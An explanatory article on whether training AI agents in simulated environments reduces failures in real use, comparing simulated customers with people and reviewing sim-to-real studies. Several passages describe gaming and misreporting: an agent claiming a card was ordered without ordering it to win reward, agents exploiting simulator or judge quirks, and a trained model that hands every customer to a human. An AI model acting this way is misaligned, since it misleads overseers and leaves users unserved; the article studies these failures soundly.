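# Does training AI agents in simulation make them fail less in real use?

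## The claim, and the steps it depends on

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more. Developers connect the model to software tools. The model writes a request such as "look up this order", a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Agents like this answer customers' questions, write code, browse the web and operate phones. Other kinds drive cars or move robots.

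Developers train and test many agents in simulated environments, which respond to the agent's actions in place of real users, real software or the physical world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these environments, gives cost, safety and privacy as the main reasons. Real situations also don't repeat, so a developer can't run the same real test twice.

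Suppose a customer tells a bank's AI agent that a replacement card never arrived. The agent orders another without noticing that the bank already sent a new one yesterday. Each new card cancels the last, so the card that arrives first doesn't work. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of a real card agent at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, the second of which added "prevention of recent duplicate reissues".

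The duplicate order is an edge case, an unusual situation in which an agent is more likely to fail than in ordinary use. Most customers who ask for a card have no replacement in the post, so a sample of typical conversations may contain no duplicates. A developer can produce hundreds in simulation. A user simulator, a language model playing the customer, makes the complaint, and other software simulates the bank's records, which already include yesterday's order.

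Training then often uses reinforcement learning. The agent tries the case many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model towards attempts that scored higher. Suppose the reward is 1 if exactly one working card is on its way at the end and 0 otherwise. Attempts in which the agent happened to check for an earlier order will score better, so checking becomes more common.

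An agent trained in simulation is expected to fail less in live deployment, where real people use it and its actions have real consequences. This is plausible, but it depends on several successive steps all going right.

### Four steps that can each fail

1. The failure that turns up in simulation also occurs in reality.
2. Training removes it in simulation.
3. The fix carries over to reality.
4. Nothing that used to work breaks.

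When an agent fails in simulation, the simulator may be at fault. If an agent orders a replacement card, the bank's records should show the old card cancelled, a new one issued and a delivery scheduled. In some simulated environments, another language model makes up these changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of seven leading models with that of real code. When an action changed nothing in the records, the models got the resulting records right at least 97% of the time. When three to six things had to change at once, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the records exactly right in 8.5% of cases, even though its message to the agent was correct in 76.5%. The models answered without extended reasoning and the test required an exact match, so these scores are on the low side. A bank simulated this way can confirm a card order but fail to record it. If the agent then checks,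 finds no order and places another, the developer sees a duplicate even though the agent did nothing wrong.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) build customer service agents for Keeta, Meituan's food delivery service. In *CARE*, they trace failures to the model, its written procedures, its tools, the surrounding software, the simulator, the automated judge or the infrastructure. Only a failure of the model calls for training. Also, if real customers run into a failure that the simulator never produces, simulated training will fix it only indirectly, if at all.

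Even if the duplicate order is a real problem, the agent still learns to do whatever earns the reward. If the reward depends on the simulated customer leaving satisfied, the agent can earn it by writing that a card is on its way without ordering one. Researchers call getting a high training score in a way the designers did not intend "reward hacking". The simulator that Jiang and colleagues use for testing prevents this particular trick by counting a refund only if the simulated system executed it.

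Even with a sound reward, practice sometimes doesn't help. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 4,000 deliberately disturbed tool-use cases and compared it with one trained on clean cases. Misleading information about tools lowered accuracy by 33 points for the model trained on disturbed cases and by 45 points for the other. Decoy tools, most of which had the same name as the right one, lowered accuracy by 14 to 15 points for both models, even though the model trained on disturbed cases had practised with such decoys.

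Next, the fix has to work in real use. Perhaps the simulated customer always mentions the earlier order, and the agent has learned to react to the mention instead of checking the records. Real customers may not bring it up. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a simulated pass holds up with real devices in a smart home. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but a camera in the room caught 42 failures lasting less than a second. Checks made after the light had settled missed them, so whether they count as failures depends on when the light is checked. Such a short delay matters little in a lamp, but a bank's records can lag too, and an agent that checks them too early won't see yesterday's order.

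The remaining danger is a regression, which is when an update makes the agent fail at something the previous version handled correctly. An agent with heavy practice on duplicates might start refusing replacements to people whose cards really were stolen. Because edge cases are rare, a small regression on ordinary cases can outweigh a complete fix. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 card conversations involve a duplicate, and the old agent gets half of them wrong. If training removes all 50 failures but the new agent wrongly refuses one in every thousand of the other customers, that adds about 100 new failures and leaves the bank worse off.

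Training can also go wrong much more visibly. When Jiang and colleagues applied preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, to a small batch of repaired conversations, the model began handing customers to a human immediately and passed 15.1% of simulated cases. The method they adopted scored 94.1%. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest a subtler problem. Their training made the model give up less often after an error and retry more. Retrying is right for a lookup, but if a card order went through just before the connection dropped, retrying it can leave the customer with two cards.

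Losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of simulated failures are real, training removes 80% of those, and 80% of the fixes carry over to real use. Then about half of the simulated failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) lead to a real improvement, before subtracting any regressions.

### Prediction, screening and training

"Simulation makes our agent better" can mean at least three things:

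- Prediction: the simulator forecasts live behaviour. If the agent sends duplicate cards in 4% of simulated cases, it does so in about 4% of comparable real ones.
- Screening: simulation helps decide which version of an agent goes forward to a live test.
- Training: practice on the failures that simulation turns up reduces live failures.

Good prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for good screening. A simulator that lands within three points of the live success rate predicts fairly well, but is of little use for choosing between versions that differ by one point. If simulated scores run 20 points too high for every version, the better version still scores higher. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to choose what to test on customers, and call exact replication of live metrics "unnecessary". Their simulator correctly identified the best and worst of four deployed versions,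 though it exaggerated how badly the worst one did.

Evidence that a simulator is useful for screening agents is an even weaker guide to whether it is useful for training them. Screening chooses among a few finished versions, which leaves little room to select for behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent over many attempts towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits those mistakes. A ranking that held for versions developed elsewhere may therefore not hold for a version trained inside the simulator. Screening is also followed by a live test, often an A/B test that assigns users at random to one of two versions, so a bad choice mostly just wastes an experiment.

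*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, makes a similar point about robots. Simulation can rank control programs much as real trials do, but this is evidence about the benchmark (the standard test), not about any individual program. The survey reports that for one system that writes robot programs, 8 of the 10 tasks solved in simulated scenes also succeeded on the real robot.

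Over five rounds of updates, Jiang and colleagues cut confirmed failures in simulated conversations from 6.42% to 1.97%, and live customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below the model they wanted to replace to roughly level with it. Throughout the process, a simulator helped decide which updates went forward, but the failures that drove the updates came from live conversations. The result is therefore decent evidence for training on real failures with simulated screening, but provides very little evidence about training on simulated failures.

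### The sim-to-real gap and its four sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take over a measure from robotics. For a given agent,

G = (score in simulation) − (score in reality)

where both scores use the same measure. An agent that resolves 90% of simulated card problems and 70% of real ones has a sim-to-real gap of 20 points. Developers want simulated environments with high fidelity, meaning that they behave much like the real thing, and Li and colleagues consider fidelity under-researched compared with whether an environment functions correctly.

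Liu, Chen and colleagues locate the gap in what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds, and what is rewarded. These are the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a step-by-step decision problem.

Their main example concerns observation. Tests of tool use mostly contain English requests, and many tools need English values whatever language the customer writes in. Given a request in Chinese, a model often picks the right tool but fills in Chinese values, so the call fails. The error rates below come from an earlier study by Zheng Luo and colleagues.

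| Model | Error rate, English requests | Error rate, Chinese requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% |

These are older models, and the problem has probably shrunk. In tests of newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude-Opus-4.8, *BabelArena* (2026) attributes only 3% to 5% of failures explicitly to language and finds similar failure profiles in English and Chinese. These are shares of failures, not error rates, so the figures can't be compared directly. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), by Chauhan, Butler and colleagues at Amazon, reports that supervised training, in which a model imitates correct examples, removed much of the error on their own test. That test has the opposite convention, though. The tool requires values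 in the customer's language, and the models mistakenly switched to English. A simulator with the wrong convention would teach the agent to make that mistake.

Liu, Chen and colleagues give overlapping tools as an example of how training and real use can differ in what the agent can do. In training, each tool tends to have a distinct purpose, but a company's real software may offer two tools with the same name, one of them with an empty or incorrect description of the information it needs. The bank's agent may have practised with one card-ordering tool and then encounter both an old and a new one in real use.

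Simulated tools also tend to respond promptly and completely, while real ones can time out or return incomplete records. If every simulated order gets an instant confirmation, the agent never practises handling an order that succeeds but whose confirmation goes missing.

Simulated training often rewards an agent only for completing the task, but real use also involves delay and expense. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose testing agents with hidden usage fees and misleading tool names. A narrow score can also miss other faults. After its initial training, the Keeta model completed far more simulated cases than the untuned model it started from, but reviewers confirmed more failures in its conversations.

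The most damaging source seems to depend on the test. Across 21 models, Zhou and colleagues found that typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, decoy tools by 10 to 20, error messages from tools by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found that disturbed tool outputs did the most harm. The two studies use different categories, as Zhou and colleagues count only typos and rewording as observation problems, while Zheng and colleagues group observation with whatever the tools return. Both teams compared clean simulation with disturbed simulation, so their results are only a proxy for G.

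### When the gap grows and the agent still improves

Suppose training raises the card agent's success rate from 60% to 90% in simulation and from 55% to 60% with real customers. The agent now does better with real customers, even though the gap between its simulated and real success rates has grown sixfold, from 5 points to 30.

What the gap misses is how much of the simulated improvement showed up in reality. The transfer ratio measures this:

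transfer ratio = (improvement in reality) ÷ (improvement in simulation) = 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.17

The change in the gap between simulated and real scores equals the simulated improvement multiplied by (1 − transfer ratio), here 30 × (1 − 0.17), or about 25 points. So the gap grows whenever the simulated score rises and the ratio is below 1, whether training helps real users a little, does nothing for them (a ratio of 0), or harms them (a negative ratio). A growing gap is therefore a reason to trust the simulated score less, but it doesn't show whether the training was worth doing.

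Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured a much better ratio in *MobileGym*. They trained a small model to operate apps on a simulated phone, then tested the original and trained versions on a real one. On 59 tasks, success rose from 33.9% to 76.7% in simulation and from 32.2% to 72.9% on the real phone. The gain was 40.7 points on the real phone and 42.8 in simulation, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.95. The gap between simulated and real success still grew, from 1.7 to 3.8 points. In one real task, the original version kept pressing a disabled "Post" button on Reddit, while the trained version worked out that the post needed a label first.

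Wu and colleagues call this an existence proof, which seems right. They chose the 59 tasks based on how the two versions had done in simulation, leaving out most of the tasks that both had failed, and they used one phone. Over the full set of 256 tasks, simulated success rose only from 9.4% to 22.2%. The model also practised on a general set of phone tasks rather than on failures found in a simulator. The result shows that a skill learned in simulation can carry over almost completely, but it doesn't show how often a fix for an edge case would carry over.

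A transfer ratio is meaningful only if both improvements are measured on the same kind of case. Suppose the bank's agent goes from 50% to 100% success on duplicate orders, both in simulation and with real customers. The correct ratio is 1. But if only one in a thousand real conversations involves a duplicate order, the success rate across all customers rises by 0.05 percentage points. A developer who divides that by the 50-point gain in simulation gets a ratio of 0.001.

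## Simulated customers compared with real people

A simulated customer is useful for finding edge cases only if the agent fails with it in much the same ways as with people. Researchers have checked this most closely on τ-bench, a benchmark the AI company Sierra released in 2024 to test customer service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In each task, a language model plays the customer from a short script. One script describes someone who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent doesn't see the script, but it has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database exactly matches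 the expected result and, in some tasks, whether the agent's messages contain certain facts. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the tasks, the agent and the scoring the same but replaced the simulated customer with people. They paid 451 participants in the United States to act out the scripts and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

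The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse than with people when the simulated customer was one of four models that developers had trained specially to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following a complicated script rather than to greater realism.

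### How simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared the customers' messages on four dimensions, using word lists and pattern matching:

- Communication style includes length and politeness. Among people's messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%.
- Information pattern is how much the customer reveals, and how early. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, put 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers into an average message. People put in 2.6.
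- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. GPT-4o changed its request in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%. The count includes all messages, not just those that follow an error, so it is a loose measure of how customers react to one.

These habits can hide failures. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave a name and postcode in a full sentence, and the agent found the order at once. A person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent couldn't verify the account. That person needed eight turns instead of three. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, but it shows how a simulated customer that writes in full sentences can keep a developer from seeing how the agent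 handles a failed lookup.

To score a simulator, the researchers compare its rate on each feature (M) with the human rate (H):

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

The score is 100 when the rates are equal. GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

### Whether the agent fails on the same tasks

A developer looking for failures cares less about politeness than about where the agent succeeds and fails. For this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, which they take from the agent's average success across all the simulators. They then compute a calibration error:

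calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |s_b − h_b|

The sum runs over the bins, where bin b contains n_b of the N tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates in that bin with the simulator and with people. For example, an agent might solve 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with the simulator, but 80% and 40% with people. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, its overall success rate is 60% either way, but the calibration error is 0.10 because the two rates differ by 10 percentage points in each bin.

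The bins keep an error on easy tasks from cancelling an opposite error on hard ones, but errors can still cancel within a bin. If an agent failed on one half of a bin's tasks with the simulator and on the other half with people, the calibration error would be zero. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a simulator finds the edge cases where agents fail with people.

The remaining measure compares how participants and language models rated the same conversations for success, efficiency, smoothness and so on. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of the four behavioural scores, the agreement between the two sets of ratings, and 100 × (1 − calibration error). Comparing groups of participants with one another gives an index of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

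| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Agreement of ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.172 | 0.081 |
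| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and the ratings account for 4. Calibration error adds less than 1. The gap therefore mostly reflects how simulated customers write and rate the agent, and is a poor guide to how often the agent fails with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, yet its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people. This result is more encouraging for simulation than the index is, but two groups of people already differ by about 8 points per bin, so the measure can't detect small errors.

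All of these models are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily simulate customers better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the most capable models in the comparison, scored 61.7 on the index, well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Better instructions didn't help much either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people on those tasks. But its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

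### Rewards and customers' own judgements

Participants' judgments of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the reward. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between their judgments and the reward was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

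Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes in τ-bench. Princeton's benchmark page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50. Some answer keys are wrong or contradict the airline's policy, and some tasks ask for flights on dates that have passed. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing gets a reward of 0, while the participant correctly reports a success. An agent that does nothing can also earn full reward, because the database should stay unchanged when the right response is to refuse a request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, and Princeton offers a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues used the original version. These faults affect comparisons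 between people and simulators less, because both faced the same tasks.

Participants can also be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. A bank customer may well leave satisfied even if the agent ordered a duplicate card, so a survey would miss a mistake that a database check would catch. But the database won't show that the agent made the customer repeat an account number four times. A reward based on only one of these measures would not train the agent to avoid some real failures.

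Language models are a poor substitute for human participants in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent far higher than the participants did on human-likeness, higher on willingness to use it again, and slightly lower on task completion.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model playing the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs that varied by over 3 points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Still, a developer who upgraded the customer model between two tests could easily mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in the agent.

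They then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty and gave them to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They measured difficulty by the agent's success rate over five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. With the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the hardest tasks, which it had failed all five times in simulation, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Simulation had understated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

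The result for the hardest tasks is less striking than it looks, because those tasks were picked for having failed five times in a row. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of doing that (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so tasks picked this way would tend to go better on a new attempt even with the same simulator. This doesn't explain the result for the moderate tasks, where a rerun would probably have stayed near 60%, but there were only three of them.

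The most useful part of the study for anyone training on simulated failures is the question of who caused them. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

So in two out of five failures, the simulated customer made a mistake and the agent didn't. A developer who trains on every failed conversation would penalise the agent for these too. That can still be useful, since real customers also make mistakes and a good agent catches some of them, but only if the simulator's mistakes resemble real customers' mistakes.

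The figure for people includes some failures caused by the study itself, because participants could misread the script or skip a line of it. Real customers can't misread what they want, so the agent might do better with them than with paid participants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to screen out conversations in which participants played their part badly, though that may also have removed some realistic carelessness. Real customers also have their own money at stake and may be angrier or more persistent than participants. Nubank avoided the need for acting by comparing simulated conversations with those of actual customers.

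### Failures that simulation misses

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent served some people much worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the older AAVE group had only 22 people. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE and 20.3 for AAVE. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

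The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 32.2% of simulated conversations and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. If an agent misunderstands how certain customers write, a simulator that doesn't write that way will rarely reveal the problem, and running more simulations won't help. Giving the simulator a name and a home city brought simulated success rates closer to those of Indian participants but further from those of Kenyan participants.

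Both studies probably understate how much simulation misses, because they gave people and models the same scripts. They compare the agent's failures only in situations that the designers of τ-bench thought of, and edge cases are often problems that no designer imagined.

### Judging a simulator

The way an agent talks can change how well a simulated customer does its own job. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (late 2026) reports that the same simulator completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the agent replied only that an attempt had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent restated what it had just tried. In one case, the simulator was meant to ask for five models of taxi in turn. With the terse agent, it asked for three and then moved on to booking a restaurant. With the agent that restated its attempts, it reached the fourth model, which was available.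 An agent training against this simulator could therefore earn more reward by repeating everything back, whether or not real customers need the reminder.

The choice of simulator matters less in some tests. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, one agent's success varied only slightly when different models played the customer. The benchmark's instructions specify the order of the customer's actions and when to hand control back, which leaves less room for the simulators to differ. But similar results across simulators don't show that they behave like real people, since all of them could be too cooperative.

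In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models to simulate customers, using about 88,000 real support chats from a telecoms company. The best of these had half a billion parameters, and volunteers could barely tell its conversations from real ones, though a trained classifier could identify its full conversations 97.7% of the time. The volunteers found GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic. As a judge, however, GPT-4o-mini rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than the real customers, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the least realistic simulator.

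In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested whether simulators that seem more human also reproduce an agent's failures better, using 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected. They checked whether each simulator led the agent to succeed and fail with the same customers on the same tasks as in the human conversations, and to make the same kinds of error. This keeps opposite differences from cancelling out, as they can when results are grouped by difficulty. The simulators that seemed most human were not reliably the best at reproducing the agent's failures. Kantharuban and Mueller's method, which turns a record of how a person behaved into instructions for the simulator, reproduced failures better than the other persona-based methods they tried.

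Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instead sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, such as making it approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal, and checked whether existing measures detected the faults. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index missed all ten. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six, and the researchers' own set detected all ten, which isn't surprising because they designed it with these faults in mind. The test also used sessions in which people build apps, games and documents, whereas the index is based on airline and retail tasks. The index's misses are still informative, because counting polite words can't reveal that a customer has accepted something broken. Some of the new measures also rated the simulator as more realistic when its conversations were cut short, because it normally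 went on longer than people do.

Simulated users can also misjudge work that nobody has sabotaged. One asked two agents for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. The first agent delivered the image files, but the second supplied only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so rewarding an agent for that reply would not train it to make the files.

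## Assistants trained with different simulated users, then tested on people

A flawed simulator might still be good enough to train with. The most direct test is to train copies of one assistant with different simulators and have people compare the results. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using a chat assistant that doesn't use tools.

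### One assistant, four simulated users

Every version of the assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with three billion parameters. The training method and the judges stayed the same, and only the simulated user changed.

The simulations were based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT models. For each conversation, a language model summarised what the person wanted, such as turning a web page into a PDF. The simulated user received this summary, but the assistant had to infer the user's goal from the conversation. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which also had the summary, each gave the assistant a score from 0 to 10 for how well it had helped. The average was the assistant's reward.

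The assistant held five conversations from each starting point. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, then compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If five conversations get rewards of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the best has an advantage of about +1.6, the worst about −1.6 and the rest 0. Training makes the replies in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

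The researchers built all four simulators on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family:

- Basic role-play: the model follows instructions to act like a human user who gives little detail and sometimes makes mistakes. It writes every message, including the first. Most earlier work on training assistants used simulators like this.
- Role-play with real openings: the first message comes from WildChat, and the model writes the rest.
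- Role-play with personas: the opening is real, and the model's instructions vary at random. Some describe an impatient user, others one who makes a lot of typos.
- Fine-tuned: the opening is real, and the model has learned from about 269,000 WildChat conversations to write what the user wrote next, including when to stop.

### What people preferred

The 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They used two of three assistants: one untrained, one trained with basic role-play and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The two assistants' replies appeared side by side without names. Participants chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. In the win rates below, a tie counts as half a win.

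| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with basic role-play made no difference that participants could detect, but they had a modest but clear preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This is good evidence that simulated training can carry over to real people, and that whether it does can depend on the simulator's quality.

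It is much weaker evidence about failures. Even with a 58% win rate, training could have made many responses worse, since participants still preferred the untrained assistant about four times in ten. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tended to lose when people wanted something short or in a strict format. One participant rejected its draft because it had headed the paragraphs "First Paragraph" and "Second Paragraph". The study didn't count how often training introduced faults like this. Participants chose ordinary writing tasks from a list, so it didn't target edge cases either. Measuring the effect of edge-case training would require a comparison that isolates that training.

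The human study also can't separate the effect of who writes the opening message from the effect of who writes the later ones. Basic role-play and the fine-tuned simulator differ in both, and nobody tested the two intermediate versions on people. This assistant had only one training run with each simulator, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

### Results on recorded conversations

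WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users, helps with both problems. The assistant writes the next reply in a recorded conversation. Three language models that were not used in training then check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
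| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings alone raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points over basic role-play. Replacing the role-played follow-ups with the fine-tuned simulator's added another 4.9 points. The openings may therefore explain some of the preference in the human study, but probably not most of it. Suh and colleagues repeated the training with an assistant half the size, and the simulators ranked in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

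The benefit depended heavily on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with basic role-play, by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. In mathematics and coding, there was no significant difference. The researchers suggest that success on these tasks depends mostly on solving the problem, which practice in conversation doesn't teach. That is a reason for caution about agents, because some of their work, such as noticing yesterday's card order in a bank's records, is more like debugging than writing a blog post.

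An assistant trained without any simulator did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It practised writing single replies to recorded WildChat conversations, with the same judges and training method. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements and won 49.3% of comparisons between the two. It also beat all three assistants trained with role-play. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising on what real users wrote, whether or not a simulator continues the conversation.

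WildBench favours that assistant because it tests exactly what the assistant practised. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. Practice over several turns can also teach things that single replies can't, such as asking a question now to give a better answer later. But the participants never tried the assistant trained without a simulator, so it isn't clear that people would notice the difference.

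### Larger simulators

Using a more capable model to simulate users from the persona instructions did not significantly change the assistants' performance. Assistants met 57.7% of the requirements when trained with the original simulator, 57.5% with Qwen3-14B and 59.2% with Qwen3-32B, although both Qwen3 models are much stronger than the original.

Size did help the fine-tuned simulators. Assistants trained with the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, respectively. The researchers argue that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns to imitate people more closely. Consistent with this, the larger fine-tuned models predicted real users' messages better.

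Simulators generally produced better assistants when they matched people in the length and meaning of their messages and in when they ended the conversation. Matching people's capitalisation or average word length made no visible difference. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation themselves, so an assistant trained with them had little chance to learn that a user might give up.

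### Tests with an unfamiliar simulator

Studies with participants are slow and expensive, so Suh and colleagues propose testing each assistant with simulators it didn't train with. The assistant should do well with all of them if it has learned to help users in general, but its score should drop if it has learned the habits of one simulator.

The scores below are average rewards, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. The second fine-tuned simulator learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models, and no assistant trained with it.

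| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with a basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score in that simulator by 20.0 points, almost as much as the 21.6 points from training with the fine-tuned simulator. Yet people noticed an improvement only in the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The simulator scores measure rewards and the human tests measure preferences, so these figures don't give a transfer ratio, but similar gains in simulation had different effects on people.

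In the test with unfamiliar simulators, the two assistants did equally well when basic role-play was used as the user, but the one trained with basic role-play was almost 10 points behind when the second fine-tuned simulator was used. The difference between the assistant trained with real openings and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator also grew with each turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same with the role-player.

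However, the test has been checked against people with only three assistants, and it got one of the three comparisons wrong. With both fine-tuned simulators, training with basic role-play appeared to improve the assistant by about 12 points, but participants saw no improvement. This may be because the same judges supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so an assistant that has learned to score well with them keeps that advantage with any simulator. The second fine-tuned simulator also learned from the same kind of data as the first, which may favour the assistant trained with the first. The test therefore looks useful for screening several trained versions of an assistant, but a good score doesn't show that training helped real users.

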